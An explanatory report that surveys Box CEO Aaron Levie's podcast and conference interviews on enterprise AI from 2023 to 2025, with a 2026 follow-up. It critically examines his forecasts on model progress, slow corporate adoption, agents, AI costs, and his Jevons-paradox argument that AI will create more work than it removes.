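# Aaron Levie's podcast and conference interviews on AI, 2023 to 2025

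## Who is Aaron Levie, and where did he speak about AI between 2023 and 2025?

Aaron Levie is the co-founder and chief executive of Box, an American company that stores and manages documents for businesses. He started it in 2005 with Dylan Smith, who had gone to the same high school near Seattle, and took it public in 2015. By May 2025, Box had about 2,800 employees, more than $1 billion in yearly revenue and nearly $245 million in profit, according to GeekWire's *Box CEO Aaron Levie on AI agents, enterprise data and the future of work*. Levie traces the idea for Box to a student internship at Paramount. He spent much of it copying distribution deals for television shows and wondering why people still faxed them, according to M+E Daily's *HITS 2024* (2024).

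Many of Box's customers are enterprises, the industry's term for large organisations that buy software. In early 2025, Levie said in Cognitive Revolution's *Aaron Levie, CEO of Box, on Box AI* that Box had about 115,000 customer companies and stored well over 100 billion files. Its customers include Morgan Stanley, AstraZeneca and the US Air Force. They pay Box to store their contracts, financial records and marketing material, control who can open each file, and automate routine steps such as approvals.

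Nearly all of this is unstructured data, which means information held in documents, images and other files rather than in the rows of a database. Software has been able to search and add up database rows for decades. But Levie said in CXOTalk's *Practical Advice on Enterprise AI from CEO of Box* (2023) that a contract or a memo was useful only while somebody was reading it. Large language models changed that. These AI systems ("models" for short) are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, write and code. They can read a lease as easily as a person can, and much faster.

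Levie told CXOTalk that getting a model to answer from a company's own files takes several steps. Software first turns the text of each document into vector embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings, and stores them in a database. When an employee asks a question, the system finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and passes them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The company also needs an interface for employees to type questions into and a check on permissions. Levie had heard of firms that forgot the permissions check, so employees could get answers from files they weren't allowed to open. He estimated that a customer building all this alone would need hundreds of engineers. Box's sales pitch was that it already held the files and the permissions.

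### How he came to the subject

By his own account, Levie did not foresee any of this. In the spring of 2024, he told Fortune about a chat he had with friends "deep into AI" about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They asked whether Box used language models for anything. According to *Box CEO Aaron Levie remembers the moment he realized ChatGPT was a game changer* (Oreskovic, 2024), he mentioned some basic text classification and "a security thing", and the conversation ended there. Three months later, he thought the technology would change every part of the business. He had missed its "horizontal generalizability", meaning that a single model had become good enough to be useful across many unrelated kinds of work.

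He had given CXOTalk a more technical explanation the previous September, saying that OpenAI had released a chat window together with a model it had tuned with human feedback to give good answers. Before that, people who tried these models typed into a bare text box and the model continued their text, which meant little to anyone outside the field.

Levie told the Fortune story from memory, well over a year after the event. There is still some reason to believe it, because he admits overlooking what his company now sells. Box announced Box AI, its tools for questioning, summarising and drafting documents, in May 2023. Some of what it then sold as AI had begun earlier. Oreskovic presents Box Hubs, which gathers scattered files on one subject, as an early product of the new models. But Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, says Box first developed Hubs before the AI boom, so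 that staff could pick out the authoritative version of a document. A small, curated set of files later turned out to help AI give accurate answers.

Levie has a commercial interest in most of what he says about AI. Box sells AI tools, buys models from several developers and gains when companies adopt AI widely. It trains no foundation model of its own. TBPN Digest's *Aaron Levie on enterprise AI* (2025) reports that Box made this decision in about six and a half minutes, because OpenAI, Google and others were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on training such models. Box would also benefit from a price war among those developers. In Semafor's *CEOs of Zoom and Box debate our AI future* (2024), Levie said Box was building for a future in which the price of AI has dropped to basically zero. Eric Yuan, the head of Zoom, then wondered whether artificial general intelligence (AGI),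 a system able to do almost any mental task, might leave the two of them with no need to work. Levie joked that he was not "in any rush to get to AGI" because nobody would need documents either.

Levie's reports of what companies want also come largely from sales-related meetings, such as a dinner Box hosted for about 15 chief information officers in September 2023, and the hundred or more customer conversations he counted for early 2025 in Masters of Scale's *The enterprise AI revolution is underway*. Most of these people had already bought from Box or were considering it, so his reports are good evidence of what interested buyers were asking for, but not of what other companies were doing.

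### The appearances in order

Levie gave at least two dozen interviews and talks about AI between 2023 and 2025. Those from 2023 are mostly about chat, especially chatting with documents. In May he appeared on This Week in Startups, the investor Jason Calacanis's podcast. In July he spent an hour on the Big Technology Podcast discussing the week's news, mainly Meta's release of its Llama 2 model. TheWrap's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Talks AI's Business Potential and Who Gets Ahead* printed highlights of that conversation. He was unsure that consumers wanted chatbots at all, since they could often get the same answer with two clicks on an ordinary screen. He saw a clearer use for them in business, because no earlier tool, including search, could answer questions about a large set of documents.

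Levie next appeared on CXOTalk in September, where the industry analyst Michael Krigsman asked him what heads of technology should do. Levie, who did not use the word "agent" in the interview, advised them to set up a working group, stay free to switch models, and let staff experiment.

BoxWorks, Box's annual customer conference, took place online that October. The keynote, titled "Unstructured Data Matters" in Box's *Keynote* abstract, featured Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a longtime friend of Levie's, as the guest. According to TechTarget's *Box and OpenAI CEOs discuss the future of enterprise AI*, Levie asked Altman whether he had expected ChatGPT to spread so fast and told him that the cost of AI had to come down. They also touched on jobs and regulation. Levie briefed investors during the event, on 11 October according to M+E Daily's *Box CEO* (2023), and told them that the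 real impact would come from bringing AI to whole organisations, not just to individual workers.

Several of Levie's 2024 interviews dealt with politics and regulation. In April he spoke to CNBC for nine minutes about hiring, Google and how regulators should tackle AI, in TechCheck's *Box CEO Aaron Levie on AI Regulation, Plus Interest Rates' Impact* (2024). He talked to Steven Overly of POLITICO Tech twice, in August for *Silicon Valley's political rifts are going viral* and the week after the November election for *This tech CEO backed Harris, but says Dems should embrace Elon Musk* (2024). In December he joined Calacanis and two other investors on the All-In Podcast for *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google's AI comeback*, which covered AI policy, federal spending and cryptocurrency. He also returned to the Big Technology Podcast in May to discuss what cheaper, faster and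 smarter AI would make possible.

The shift to AI agents was visible at BoxWorks 2024, which *Intelligent Content Management Innovations at BoxWorks 2024* (Bueno, 2024) dates to mid-November. An AI agent is a model given tools, data and instructions to carry out a task with several steps. In its account of the conference, Box (2024) says Box AI began as an assistant that answered questions and grew into a platform on which customers build agents. The new product, Box AI Studio, let customers pick a model from one of several developers, write instructions for it and limit who could use the resulting agent. For example, a customer could restrict a sales agent to authorised sales staff.

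Box's *Weekly Round Up* (2024) lists three conversations that Levie held on stage there. He talked with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about how AI would change work in every business, and with the film director Ron Howard. The third was a panel with Yuan and Denise Dresser, the head of Slack. Zoom's *CEO Panel* (2024) lists the panel's topics as collaboration, the workforce and the ethics of using AI in workplace decisions. Levie also opened an online "AI workforce summit" that year, according to Qualified's *Rise of the AI Workforce*.

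Agents were then the main topic of his interviews in the first eight months of 2025. At Cisco's AI Summit in January, he told the AI adviser Allie Miller that 2025 would be for agents what 2023 had been for chat. The Cognitive Revolution interview came soon afterwards, since Labenz refers in it to the start of 2025 and to his own recent episode on R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January.

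In that interview Levie described the path as three uses of stored files. The first is asking a model questions about them, such as giving it 100 sales presentations and asking how best to sell a product. The second is extraction, in which a model copies the renewal date and the parties' names from every contract into a database, where ordinary software can sort them and trigger reminders. The third is having an agent review a contract, pick out the riskiest clauses and send the contract to the right person.

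Levie discussed the same theme on several podcasts through the spring. He spoke to the Wall Street Journal's Bold Names in February and to TBPN, a technology talk show, in March. In April he talked with the investor Matt Turck for 76 minutes about Box's AI platform, what worked and what did not with agents, and the dangers of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a company's own material. FirstMark's *Box's Big AI Leap* (2025) outlines that conversation.

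Levie's interview with Bob Safian for Rapid Response, a Masters of Scale programme, dates from May 2025. Pioneers of AI carried it on 24 May as *The enterprise AI revolution is underway, with Box's Aaron Levie* (2025). In it, he said that Box's first breakthrough had been talking to its data, and that about a year before the interview people had begun to ask what would happen if models could think for longer, use tools and go back to check an answer. On GeekWire's podcast the same month, he talked more about his own habits. He said he used AI for strategy plans, market research and prototypes, but wrote his own social media posts to make sure he understood the subject.

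That summer he also appeared on Matthew Berman's show and returned to the Big Technology Podcast to discuss OpenAI's failed purchase of the coding company Windsurf and whether AI was a bubble. In August, Levie, Casado and colleagues (2025) compared competing definitions of an AI agent in *Aaron Levie and Steven Sinofsky on the AI-Worker Future*, from a task left running in the background to an autonomous intern. They also discussed why agents were looking more like networks of specialised sub-agents than one general intelligence.

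In September, Levie's emphasis shifted to what an agent needs before it can do useful work. Brandom (2025) interviewed him for *Box CEO Aaron Levie on AI's 'era of context'* as BoxWorks opened. "Context" means the data and instructions available to a model when it works. Box was launching Box Automate, which Brandom likens to an operating system for agents. Box's agenda lists Levie's keynote as "The AI-first enterprise". "AI-first" is his term for running a company so that AI speeds up each step of its work. A week earlier, he had discussed Box's discounted sales to the federal government in POLITICO Tech's *Why AI companies are cutting Trump a deal* (2025). In October, he told Dan Shipper in Every's *Transcript* (2025) how Box was bringing AI into its own departments without cutting jobs.

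Box released products in much the same order as Levie discussed them. He told Labenz that extraction was about to roll out, and Box launched extraction agents in February 2025 and agents for search and research in May. His interviews therefore partly previewed what Box was about to sell, although the whole industry was moving from chat to agents in those months and he would probably have discussed agents anyway. His emphasis on "context" was close to a point he had made to CXOTalk in 2023, that AI was useless on badly organised data. By 2025, agents were increasingly reading that data, so its organisation mattered more.

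### The written record

| Date | Appearance | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Big Technology Podcast | Lightly edited highlights in TheWrap |
| September 2023 | CXOTalk, Michael Krigsman | Full transcript from CXOTalk |
| October 2023 | BoxWorks, with Sam Altman | Press report in TechTarget |
| April 2024 | CNBC | Short description from TechCheck |
| May 2024 | Big Technology Podcast | Episode title from Big Technology Podcast |
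| August 2024 | POLITICO Tech, Steven Overly | Summary from POLITICO Tech |
| November 2024 | BoxWorks, with Dario Amodei and others | Session listing from Box |
| November 2024 | POLITICO Tech, Steven Overly | Summary from POLITICO Tech |
| December 2024 | All-In | Unedited machine transcript of the All-In Podcast |
| January 2025 | Cisco AI Summit, Allie Miller | Short summary from Cisco |
| Early 2025 | The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz | Full transcript from Cognitive Revolution |
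| March 2025 | TBPN | Summary from TBPN Digest |
| April 2025 | The MAD Podcast, Matt Turck | Description and chapter list from FirstMark; transcript in a podcast app |
| May 2025 | Rapid Response, Bob Safian | Machine transcript from Masters of Scale |
| May 2025 | GeekWire Podcast | Summary with quotations from GeekWire |
| July 2025 | Big Technology Podcast | Topic list from Big Technology Podcast |
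| August 2025 | a16z podcast | Summary from Levie and colleagues |
| September 2025 | POLITICO Tech, Steven Overly | Summary from POLITICO Tech |
| September 2025 | BoxWorks keynote | Agenda and abstract from Box |
| October 2025 | AI & I, Dan Shipper | Full transcript from Every, with a free account |

The machine transcripts contain errors that make it risky to rely on a single word, though none hides Levie's meaning. The All-In transcript identifies speakers only by number and has "the first CEO" where Levie means the first EO, President Biden's executive order on AI. The Masters of Scale transcript has "a massive work" for what must be "a mass of work". Even the CXOTalk text has him mentioning Meta's Llama 3 in September 2023, when the latest version was Llama 2.

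The record is also uneven across the years. It includes long passages of Levie's own words from 2023 and 2025, but the fullest text from 2024 is the All-In transcript, and that conversation was largely about Washington. It is therefore hard to tell when in 2024 he turned his focus to agents.

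## How fast did he expect AI to improve, and how slowly did he expect companies to adopt it?

Throughout these three years, Levie said that AI models were improving very fast but that large companies would take years to use them well. He said models were improving because several well-funded developers kept overtaking one another. He expected adoption to be slow because of old software, scattered files and employees who already had too much to do, problems that better models would do little to fix.

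### How fast the models would improve

When Labenz asked Levie on The Cognitive Revolution in early 2025 whether AGI was coming soon, Levie said he was "downstream" of people such as Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, and could predict it no better than anyone else. But he said reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were getting "incredible results" in mathematics, logic and coding. If they kept improving at that rate, he thought, they would learn on their own and handle basically any task, so some form of AGI could arrive "within the next few years".

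Whether his forecast proves right depends largely on the "if" and on which definition of AGI is used. In the same answer, he called the definition "amorphous" and predicted only something that people would "previously" have counted as AGI.

In May 2025, Levie told Masters of Scale that technology was moving at least five to ten times faster than he had ever seen it move, in a career that included the start of the cloud, the iPhone and the iPad. This was his impression, based on how often the lead in AI changed. Earlier platform contests had two or three serious competitors, he said, while AI had five or six, any of which might briefly have the best model, and they overtook one another about once a month. But in September 2023 he had told CXOTalk that this happened weekly, or at least twice a month, so his figures don't show the lead changing more often by 2025.

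Levie made a more testable forecast in the same May interview. Programmers had GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, 12 to 18 months before ChatGPT reached everyone else, and he expected agents to spread in the same order. Programmers were having their "AI agent moment" that spring with products such as Cursor and Replit. Other office workers would have theirs one to two years later, which means between mid-2026 and mid-2027. He thought their first experience of agents would be "deep research" tools, which search the web for five or ten minutes and then write a report.

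### Why eager customers would still take a decade

Levie had sold cloud storage to the same kinds of customer for two decades, and he often compared AI with that experience. He told Labenz that companies were sceptical in the early years of the cloud. They had to move their systems out of their own data centres and trust suppliers they had never worked with, such as Amazon. They also had to accept dashboards and audit reports in place of physical control over the machines. Even the companies that agreed to move did not find it very exciting.

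Levie met a couple of dozen chief information officers and customers in New York who wanted to use AI for almost everything, even where it wasn't practical. But few companies were running it at scale, and he expected "at a minimum a decade-long change" before enterprises became AI-first.

The cloud is a questionable precedent for that number, because if resistance slowed cloud adoption, eager customers should make AI adoption faster. Levie would have to reply that resistance was only one of several obstacles, and his own accounts support this. The 15 chief information officers at Box's dinner in September 2023 were all "diving right into AI", as he told CXOTalk, but nearly all were still running experiments in single departments. Nobody yet knew what a good AI system for a large company looked like, so he advised companies to test widely and keep the design flexible.

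In 2025, companies were starting again with agents. "We are on day one of agent adoption in the enterprise," Levie told GeekWire that May, calling 2025 a year of pilot projects. He added that if you asked ten people to describe agents, you would hear about 20 times as many uses as were realistic. The same month, he told Masters of Scale that adoption of Box's tool for building agents was growing "fairly" exponentially. Both statements can be true, because the tool had been on sale for only about half a year. He gave no starting number, so the growth rate is little help in estimating how many companies were using it.

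### Reliability, cost and people

When Labenz asked what was holding companies back, Levie agreed that AI could already do far more than most of them realised, but he also pointed to the models' limits. He said nobody would accept a travel system that booked 98% of flights correctly if the other 2% left passengers at the airport without a ticket. A person can correct a marketing email before it goes out, but a company that submits a billion financial transactions a month cannot use a system that gets 0.1% of them wrong, because that would mean a million errors a month. For important work he wanted "99.99999% reliability", which would mean 100 errors a month.

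Errors also build up when an agent carries out several steps in a row. If a task has ten steps and each independently succeeds 98% of the time, all ten will succeed only about 82% of the time. If checking each step catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, each step succeeds 99.8% of the time and the whole task about 98% of the time.

Labenz doubted that reliability explained the delay. With good instructions and a few examples, he said, AI could already match people at many tasks for much less money, so companies seemed to be asking for better than human performance. Levie agreed, and attributed the delay mainly to competing priorities and internal approvals. A manager who could save 40% by switching to AI has 17 other projects, he said, and the saving might come ninth on the list. The manager would also need approval from the company's AI council and perhaps a six-month test to prove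 the saving. Levie thought AI had to be about ten times cheaper or better to justify that effort, or else fit into what people already do, as coding assistants did.

The argument about the manager's crowded list is better than the one about flights. People also make mistakes with transactions, and Levie gave no human error rate to compare with his 0.1%. A crowded list would slow adoption even if the models made no errors.

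Cost was the next obstacle. Customers told him they would love to put 10,000 agents on a problem, then looked at the price and decided to wait or go step by step. Privacy and security had been top concerns in 2023, along with copyright and the risk of lawsuits. By early 2025, he said they remained a concern "in some cases". Finally, somebody is usually doing the work already, and a company has to move that person to another role or teach them a new skill before it can automate the work.

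Labenz ended by mentioning the economist Tyler Cowen's estimate that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Levie said he would bet on more, but only "if you can let us start the clock in a few years".

### Why a model finds the wrong draft

Some errors that companies blame on AI come from their own files. Levie gave Labenz the example of an employee who asks for last quarter's revenue. The company may have a final earnings document, a first draft, and a copy of that draft with Sally's edits. All three cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so their vector embeddings are nearly the same and the search may return any of them. If it returns a draft, the model can read it correctly and still give the wrong figure.

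Search engines have a way round this on the public web. Google's original PageRank method scored a page by the links pointing to it, so a well-known news site would rank above a two-day-old blog. A large company may have 100 million files but few such signals to rank them by, since nobody links to the final version of a spreadsheet.

Box's answer was its curated hubs, which hold pointers to documents rather than copies. If someone updates a sales presentation that appears in 20 hubs, all 20 show the new version. Staff put only the authoritative version of a document into a hub, so searches there don't return drafts. Employees also tend to ask the sales hub about sales and the personnel hub about personnel, so the hub they search usually contains relevant files.

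Levie said this made Box's answers "at least 100 times better" than searching everything at once. He described no test behind the number, so it is best read as a sales claim. The mechanism is sound, but it relies on people to choose the right documents and remove outdated ones in every department, which is one more reason to expect slow adoption.

### From hubs to the "era of context"

Levie uses the word "agent" loosely, which makes his claims about adoption harder to judge. Labenz told him that he reserved the term for systems that make many decisions of their own. Levie liked that definition, but said Box had chosen "probably the broadest" one so that customers would not have to learn 17 names for similar things. Box's definition includes single-step tasks, so an employee who asks a question about one document is talking to an agent. Levie conceded that nothing "agentic" is going on in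 that case, and said people would have called many of these agents assistants two years earlier.

By BoxWorks in September 2025, he was talking about agents that do long tasks, and about how they fail. He told Brandom that customers wanted an agent to run more or less the same way every time. They feared that it would handle a couple of hundred submissions properly, make a mistake and then compound it. Even advanced systems such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could take in only so much text at once, their "context window", and on a long enough task they ran out of room and started making worse decisions.

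Box Automate divides work among agents. One might take in submissions and another review them, each with its own instructions and a limited job. The customer decides which steps follow fixed rules and which leave the agent some judgement. This is the network of specialised agents that Levie and colleagues had discussed in August. He was describing the products of 2025, so this is consistent with his forecast of AGI within a few years. When Brandom asked whether he was siding with smaller models, Levie said that Box put no limit on the length or complexity of a task, and that customers could give agents more freedom as the models improved.

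"I think we're in the era of context within AI," he told Brandom. A model may be able to review any contract, but someone has to supply the company's standard terms and show which version both parties signed. Most of that information is in documents. The argument suits Box, which stores the documents. But a model could work from the wrong draft wherever a company keeps its files, and a more intelligent model doesn't solve that problem if nothing in the files shows which version is final.

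### Several models, at falling prices

Levie has advised companies since 2023 not to commit to one AI developer. He borrowed Jeff Bezos's distinction between decisions you can reverse ("two-way doors") and decisions you are stuck with. Building directly on one developer's model is hard to reverse. If a company puts a layer of its own software between its data and the model, it can swap the model later. He admitted to CXOTalk that a tighter connection to one model would be more efficient, but he thought flexibility mattered more because the lead changed so often.

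In 2023, he also advised most companies against training their own models, because chips were scarce and expensive and he expected the cost to come down in a year or two. By 2025, he was arguing more specifically for a choice of models. The best model for a job now might be overtaken later, so customers did not want to be locked in. Forrester's *BoxWorks 2025* lists this flexibility among the features Box was building into its core product.

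He also expected competition to lower prices. On the All-In Podcast in December 2024, he predicted that the price of using a model would fall towards the cost of the computing needed to run it. If several developers offer models of similar quality, none can charge much more than that for long, because customers will switch. This argument only works if customers can switch, which Box's software lets them do.

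### What happened in 2026

Levie's forecast of fast progress has held up well. He had pointed to mathematics and coding as signs of what was coming, and AI has since advanced much further in both. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days.

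Reliability has improved less evenly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of saying it did not know. This figure is not its error rate on office work, but a company processing a billion transactions would still want to check its output.

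Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, four hundredths of a cent.

Levie was nevertheless complaining about prices by then. In CXOTalk's *Box CEO Aaron Levie*, from June 2026, he said that investors had been subsidising the tokens used by coding agents (the small pieces of text that developers charge for). That "beautiful moment" had lasted about a year, and companies now had to pay more or less what the computing cost. Prices did move towards the cost of computing, as he had predicted, but for coding agents they rose from below it. Companies also keep moving to newer models and giving them more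 to do, so their bills can grow even as the price of any given ability falls sharply. Levie thought a company might want to spend 5% of its revenue on AI alone, when companies typically spent 2% to 5% on all their technology. He also gave an example in which the wrong prompts could use up $50,000 overnight, according to CEOInterviews.AI's *Box CEO Aaron Levie* (2026).

His remedy extends the old advice about using several models. A company could have the most capable model plan a job and review the result, and have a cheaper one do most of the work in between. He expected this to become important within one to three years.

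In the June interview, Levie described adoption as "a tale of 2 cities", with the use of coding agents rising steeply. He said they could shrink a one-year project to two months and let engineers do three to ten times as much. Independent evidence suggests a smaller gain in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

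Other office work was well behind software engineering, which Levie attributed to three differences. Engineers can test their code, whereas a contract's weaknesses show only when the other side sends back changes, or in court. Engineers usually have access to all the code for their project, so their agents do too, while other office workers are always asking for permission to open something. Engineers also know how to connect an agent to other systems. He expected that extending the gains to everyone else would take "years and years".

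*Tech is in turmoil* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures that fit this picture. In the first quarter of 2026, 72% of enterprises had at least one AI system in regular operation, up from 55% in 2024, but only 28% called their adoption mature and 38% of employees used generative AI daily. Some of that use isn't real work. Levie described a large company that measured its staff by how many tokens they used, so employees had agents do "useless tasks" to reach their numbers.

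His diagnosis had also changed. In early 2025, he had refused to let the model developers "off the hook". A year later, he told a conference that the return on AI depended on redesigning work and organising context as well as on better models, according to MarketBeat's *BOX Conference*. In June 2026, he still advised companies to retry almost any failed AI project after six months, because a new model might succeed. Box had tested two of Anthropic's models the day before, and the newer one, Fable, had done something that Opus 4.8 could not.

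Box was benefiting from the demand for agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Momentum in agentic AI powers Box to a comfortable earnings and revenue beat*, credits agents with the company's better-than-expected results that December. Levie expected ordinary office workers to have their "AI agent moment" by about the middle of 2027, but it is still uncertain whether they will. In June 2026 he was calling agents for office work the defining topic of "the next few years".

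## Why does he think AI will create more work than it removes?

Levie thinks companies leave much useful work undone because they can't afford the people to do it. If AI makes that work cheap, he expects companies to do far more of it and to need people for the work that follows. He has been optimistic about jobs since 2023, but at first his reason was that AI could do so little.

In July 2023, Levie told the Big Technology Podcast that a model could handle one task before a person had to check the result, and that few jobs consist of a single kind of task. He called the common claim that AI could replace paralegals "simply not true", according to TheWrap, because a paralegal moves between email, other software, a manager, reviewing and writing. He also thought the consequences of an error were too serious for anyone to accept the liability.

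Altman was less reassuring at BoxWorks that October, telling Levie that some people had already lost their jobs to AI. According to TechTarget, he expected "more jobs, better jobs" in the future but admitted that this was little consolation to anyone losing a job now. Levie's argument is mostly about the total amount of work, so even if he is right, it doesn't answer Altman's point about the people who lose out.

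### From cheap tasks to more work

By 2025, agents could do several tasks in a row, so Levie needed a better reason than AI's limits to expect more work for people. He told Dan Shipper that October that a job is a "collection of tasks" held together by judgment, collaboration and context. In his example, reported by Every, an engineer has an agent write code but still has to decide whether the feature is worth releasing, go over it with a product manager and fit it into a larger system.

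He argued that much of what agents do would be work nobody was doing before. In May 2025 he asked Masters of Scale listeners to imagine a company with 50,000 customer contracts. The contracts might show which customers are most likely to buy its next product, but no company would assign 50 people to read them again. At an hour per contract, the reading would take one person about 25 years. If an agent could read them for $5,000, or ten cents a contract, he thought the company would do it "all day long".

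The agent's list of likely buyers then gives the sales team people to call. In May 2026, on the Platformer podcast episode *The best argument I’ve heard for why AI won't take your job*, Levie described doing something similar himself. Before a business trip, he had an AI tool rank the 50 largest companies in the area and find their chief information officers. This took 15 to 30 minutes, and he then spent two hours emailing them. He wondered whether he should hire someone to do this full-time with an agent. A year earlier, he had told GeekWire that finding more for AI to do left him "doing more work as a result". So far, though, he had done the extra work himself in the evenings, and it had not created a job for anyone else.

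Levie expects competition to push companies to spend their savings from AI on hiring. If better information helped each salesperson sell 5% more, Box could match its old sales with about 95 salespeople instead of 100. Levie said he would reinvest the gain in the sales team to grow faster, because companies that keep too much of such gains as profit become vulnerable to competitors. He made the same argument about engineers, saying that if AI lets each one produce more, each is worth more to the company, so Box would probably hire at least as many as before. A law firm could likewise serve clients it had turned away as unprofitable, because the work would cost less.

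This part of the argument is weaker than the contract example. A competitor can also use the savings to cut its prices, and other companies may then have to cut staff to match those prices. The outcome depends on whether customers want much more of the product at the lower price.

Levie's evidence that companies would use AI for new work came from his conversations with customers in early 2025, which numbered a hundred or more by his count. He guessed that 80% of the discussion about uses for AI was about things the companies had not done before. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from someone selling the product. Customers may find it easier to discuss growth plans than job cuts with a supplier, and they may never pay for the ideas they mention. Some of Box's AI tools clearly did replace existing work. One that Box showed at BoxWorks 2023 filled in requests for proposals, which averaged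 77 questions and typically took an employee a day and a half.

### The Jevons paradox and its condition

In economics, the lump of labour fallacy is the mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. Levie discussed it with the writer Azeem Azhar on Exponential View's *Inside Box's AI playbook* (2025). The amount of work can grow, but that doesn't mean AI will create more than it removes. To argue that it will, Levie relies on the Jevons paradox.

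The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised the country's total use of coal. Each engine needed less coal, but steam power became cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that total consumption rose. Levie was using the idea by early 2025, and on 26 December he published an essay about it, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

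In *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work* (Levie, 2025), he compares AI with earlier computing. The number of computers that companies used grew from hundreds of mainframes to tens of thousands of minicomputers and then millions of early personal computers. In the 1970s only the largest companies could afford powerful accounting software, and by the 2000s any barbershop could. He expects AI to make contract review, market research and programming affordable to small businesses too. A ten-person firm might never have started on its own app because building and maintaining one took several people. Now one employee can make a prototype in a few days and see whether it is useful. He predicts that demand will rise 10- or 100-fold in many areas of work.

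Whether this means more work for people depends on how much the volume of work grows compared with how much time AI saves on each task. Suppose a legal team spends two hours on each of the 100 contracts it reviews a month, or 200 hours in total, and AI cuts the time to one hour per contract. If the team then reviews 150 contracts, it gets 50% more done but works only 150 hours. Its total hours rise only if it reviews more than 200 contracts. If AI cuts the time to 12 minutes, it would have to review more than 1,000.

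Demand has to be what economists call elastic, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by more than 1%. The price of a review will usually fall by less than the human time it takes, because the company also has to pay for the AI. Demand has to respond even more strongly to keep the same people busy.

Farming shows that efficiency can reduce jobs when demand doesn't grow much. Machines and better methods made food cheaper, but people did not eat much more of it, and farming's share of American workers fell from 40% in 1900 to under 2% in 2024, according to PPC Land. Levie's own example was marketing, which he estimated had a few hundred thousand American workers in the 1970s and has a few million now, even though each can do far more with modern software. He got these figures from an AI model and called them "back of the envelope math". Total American employment also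 roughly doubled over those years, so a fivefold rise in marketing jobs would be about a 2.5-fold rise in their share. If his estimate is right, marketing is still a good example of jobs growing as workers become more efficient.

He told Shipper that if AI let Box's lawyers review contracts twice as fast, he would not halve the number of lawyers. Box would answer customers sooner, probably sell more and perhaps hire more people. For that hiring to happen, faster reviews would have to bring in enough extra business to pay for the new jobs. The number of contracts would not have to double, since those jobs could be in sales.

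When AI does the whole task, however, processing more contracts adds no human hours. Human work can grow only if the results give people more to do. If an agent reads 50,000 contracts nobody was reading and finds 500 promising customers, spending two hours on each customer would create 1,000 hours of work for the sales team. But if the company had been paying people for 10,000 hours to read those contracts, human work would fall by 9,000 hours overall.

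Levie's essay is clearer about the growth of AI's work than about the growth of human work. He predicts that most future tokens will go to work that people don't do today, which could easily come true while people work fewer hours. To connect this prediction to jobs, he adds that agents need "management, oversight, and substantial context", and that customers will expect more as agents improve. What we now think of as a job would become one task in a larger job.

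The Wall Street Journal's Bold Names had introduced the same idea in February 2025, in *The CEO Who Says Cheaper AI Could Actually Mean More Jobs*. That summer, Matthew Berman asked Levie about a forecast that half of all white-collar jobs could disappear in five years. The forecast probably came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had told Axios in May that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If so, Berman left out the important qualifier "entry-level". According to Berman's newsletter, Forward Future, Levie answered that people's job would be to make agents productive. He thought a small business that used to need 10 people might soon need 50 because it could grow. Since AI would also raise each person's output, the business's total output would have to grow more than fivefold to need that many people.

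### Would software replace paid services?

On the All-In Podcast in December 2024, Levie argued with Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and one of the hosts, about how AI would affect the software business. Palihapitiya expected spending on software to fall tenfold, but Levie expected software to take on services that people now provide, which would give software companies a much larger market.

Both could be partly right. Existing software could become much cheaper while companies spent more on agents. But Levie's answer is hard to reconcile with his claim about jobs. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million a year on software and $10 million on people who process claims. If agents take over work that costs $2 million in wages, the software supplier gains up to $2 million and the insurer no longer pays those wages. Levie can't count the same money as both new software revenue and pay for the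 claims staff.

His two claims are compatible if agents mostly do work that was never done before, as with the 50,000 contracts, or if the insurer grows enough to employ people elsewhere. They conflict wherever companies pay for more software with money they now spend on wages. TBPN Digest reports that in March 2025 he used the Jevons paradox to argue that AI would expand the market for business software. That argument is much easier to believe than his claim about jobs, because the software market grows whether agents do new work or replace people.

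On Platformer, Levie estimated that people account for about 90% of activity in business software and that agents might account for 90% in three years. He thought agents' activity would increase hugely while the number of people stayed about the same. If human activity remained constant, total activity would have to rise ninefold and agents' activity 81-fold.

Levie had not approved any project at Box to replace bought software with a program written by AI. He said rebuilding a working system would take time away from using agents on it, and Box would have to maintain the new program and fix its security flaws. This is a practical reason to doubt Palihapitiya's tenfold fall. Levie also has a financial reason to hope companies keep their employees, because much business software, including Box's, is priced per user, or "seat". He expects suppliers to keep charging for seats and add charges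 for what agents use.

### How Box decides whom to hire

Levie's hiring rule at Box follows from his argument about reinvestment. In May 2025, Bob Safian asked him whether Box meant the same thing by "AI-first" as Shopify and Duolingo, whose leaders had written memos about AI and staffing. Levie described the idea behind the Duolingo memo as requiring a team to prove that AI couldn't do a job before hiring someone. At Box, a team that shows it can use AI well is more likely to get new staff. He wanted money to go where productivity was rising, and he didn't want managers to benefit from showing that AI had failed.

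The rule gives teams a good reason to try AI, though it could also tempt them to exaggerate how much they use it. It determines which teams get new employees, not how many people Box employs. Stock Analysis' *Box, Inc. (BOX)* gives the company's headcount at the end of each January.

| Date | Employees | Change over the year |
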